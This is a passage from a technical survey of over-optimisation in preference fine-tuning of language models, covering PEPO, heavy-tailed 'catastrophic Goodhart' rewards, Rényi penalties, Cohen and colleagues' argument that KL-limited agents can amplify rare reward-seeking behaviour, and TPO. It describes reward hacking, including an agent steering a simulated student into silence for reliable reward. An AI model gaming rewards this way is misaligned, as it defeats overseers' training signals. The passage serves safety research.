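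Pessimism also helps when the assumption about where the responses came from is wrong. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often train small models on responses from larger ones. For example, UltraFeedback, a common dataset, includes responses from GPT-4. χPO's penalty then measures distance from a distribution other than the one that produced the responses.

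Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. It scores each response by the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, after an adjustment for scale, and rescales the scores to sum to one. If only one model gives an overrated response a high probability, the response stays rare. They keep the KL penalty and prove a single-model coverage guarantee for finite sets of prompts and responses. PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it also performed well at 34 billion. So a KL penalty can be enough when another mechanism guards against overestimated rewards.

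### Rewards with heavy tails

So far the reward errors have been bounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few responses get extremely high rewards by mistake. They write the reward as true quality plus error, and call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. They prove that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, some fine-tuned model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

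The construction takes all responses with rewards above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each is worth more than t, this adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is their original probability, and under heavy tails log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. Suppose that p = 1/t³ and c = 10:

| Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL | Modified χ² |
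|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence shrinks but χ² grows. If the high rewards are mistakes, the true quality of the responses need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that the KL penalty would hardly discourage such a model, but not that training will find one.

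With light tails, a limit on KL does limit the average reward. If the errors are also independent of quality, weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound. The exponential weight then splits into exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β), so fine-tuning favours good responses as strongly as it would with no errors. (For every β to have an optimal model, the tails must be lighter than exponential.)

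Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. For random token strings, it was unclear whether the larger model's rewards were light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

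Light-tailed errors do not rule out over-optimisation, because the independence condition probably fails. If a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, mediocre responses will get the highest scores, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why over-optimisation occurs in practice with light-tailed rewards.

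Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergences, the family that Blanchet and Murthy used for extreme values. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + modified χ²). Limiting χ² gives protection because the average reward can rise by at most the square root of the product of the divergence and the reward's variance under the reference model. In the example above the variance is 0.75, so a χ² limit of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.87. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for tails that can be heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept the learned reward closer to a trusted one than KL did. These experiments show that the remedy works, but they don't measure how often it is needed, because the researchers made the rewards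 heavy-tailed artificially or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens.

### When the reference model is only an imitation

A perfect reward model would remove both problems, but developers don't have one, so they rely heavily on the reference model being safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reference model may not be safe enough, even if it learned only from people who act safely. Imitation training keeps KL(people‖model) small, which is the same direction of KL as in the likelihood ball, so the model can give positive probability to actions that people never take. Fine-tuning under a KL penalty can then amplify their probability.

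For example, an imitator at a likelihood distance of 0.0001 from the people it imitates can give a probability of 0.01% to an action they never take. Fine-tuning with a KL limit of 1 can raise this to about 16%. The fine-tuned model is still within the KL limit of the imitator, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

More training data might seem to solve this. Cohen and colleagues show why it doesn't for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable model of human behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones:

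1. Take any model that fits the data, and write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then pursues high reward.
2. If the variant's description is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. The two have made the same predictions so far, so the data leave this ratio unchanged.
4. When the event occurs, at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability therefore backs the reward-seeking behaviour, and an agent can adopt it at a total KL divergence of about Δ bits.

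If Δ is 20, the share is about one in a million and the KL divergence is about 14 nats. That total covers the agent's whole remaining life, because after the switch the imitator predicts that the behaviour will continue. More data help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, which takes extremely long. A total variation limit is even worse, because it lets only reward-maximising actions gain probability, including ones to which a perfectly trusted reference model assigns zero probability.

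Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With both limits, the agent moved towards saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reliable 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. In comparisons by GPT-3.5, the original model's teaching was chosen over the agent's 85% of the time with the limit of 10 and 89% of the time with the limit of 20.

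With a limit of 10, an agent can fully adopt a pattern that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning can amplify simple patterns in an imitator's behaviour. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple, which the full argument also depends on.

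The proposed alternative is the *pessimistic imitator* from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. If the set contains the true model of the people being imitated, no action gets more probability than they would give it, so a KL limit around the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit around the people themselves, and any action they would never take stays at probability zero.

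Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. PEPO takes a similar minimum over a few models, then rescales the result instead of asking for help, as the pessimistic imitator would. Cohen and colleagues are wary of relying on such an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that it covers all relevant possibilities.

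### Ambiguity sets over preference data

Fine-tuning data can also differ from the data seen in deployment, so ordinary DRO applies here too. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) build a set of distributions around the preference data that allows three kinds of change. The shares of groups of examples can shift by a limited total variation distance, as in a restricted version of group DRO. Prompts can move a limited Wasserstein distance in the model's internal representation. Each preference label can also flip with probability up to ρ.

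The label part has a simple form. Let m be DPO's margin, which is β times the log of how much more the preferred response's probability has grown than the rejected one's. Flipping the label adds exactly m to the loss, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ × max(m, 0)

A larger margin always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. With ρ between 0 and ½, the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.94 at ρ = 0.05. This curbs overconfidence in any one label but limits amplification only loosely. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.94 still allows the preferred response's probability to grow by a factor six trillion times as large as the rejected one's.

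Jian and Yang tested the method on preference data built from a collection of emotional messages. The table gives the percentage of preferences that a model with half a billion parameters predicted correctly, without a shift and with all three shifts at once. WDPO is an earlier method that uses a single Wasserstein ball around all the data, and Dr.DPO is designed for noisy data.

| Method | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
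|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 81.27 | 75.22 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 84.21 | 78.76 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
| TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

The full method did best in every column, but nearly all of its gain in the worst group under shift came from allowing prompts to move. On their own, the group and label parts each did slightly worse than DPO there. When an attacker flipped the labels of the clearest preferences, TPO overtook the other methods at high flip rates. A method built for random label noise did best against random flips. On a public leaderboard, an 8-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions rose from 75.4 with DPO to 79.6 with TPO at ρ = 0.005, and most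 other scores barely changed.

TPO's ambiguity set keeps the pairs of responses fixed by assigning an infinite distance to any change of pair. The set therefore includes new wordings of a prompt and doubtful labels, but no comparison involving a response missing from the data. If the model overrates such a response, the worst case over this set does not reveal the error, and only the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the response's probability.
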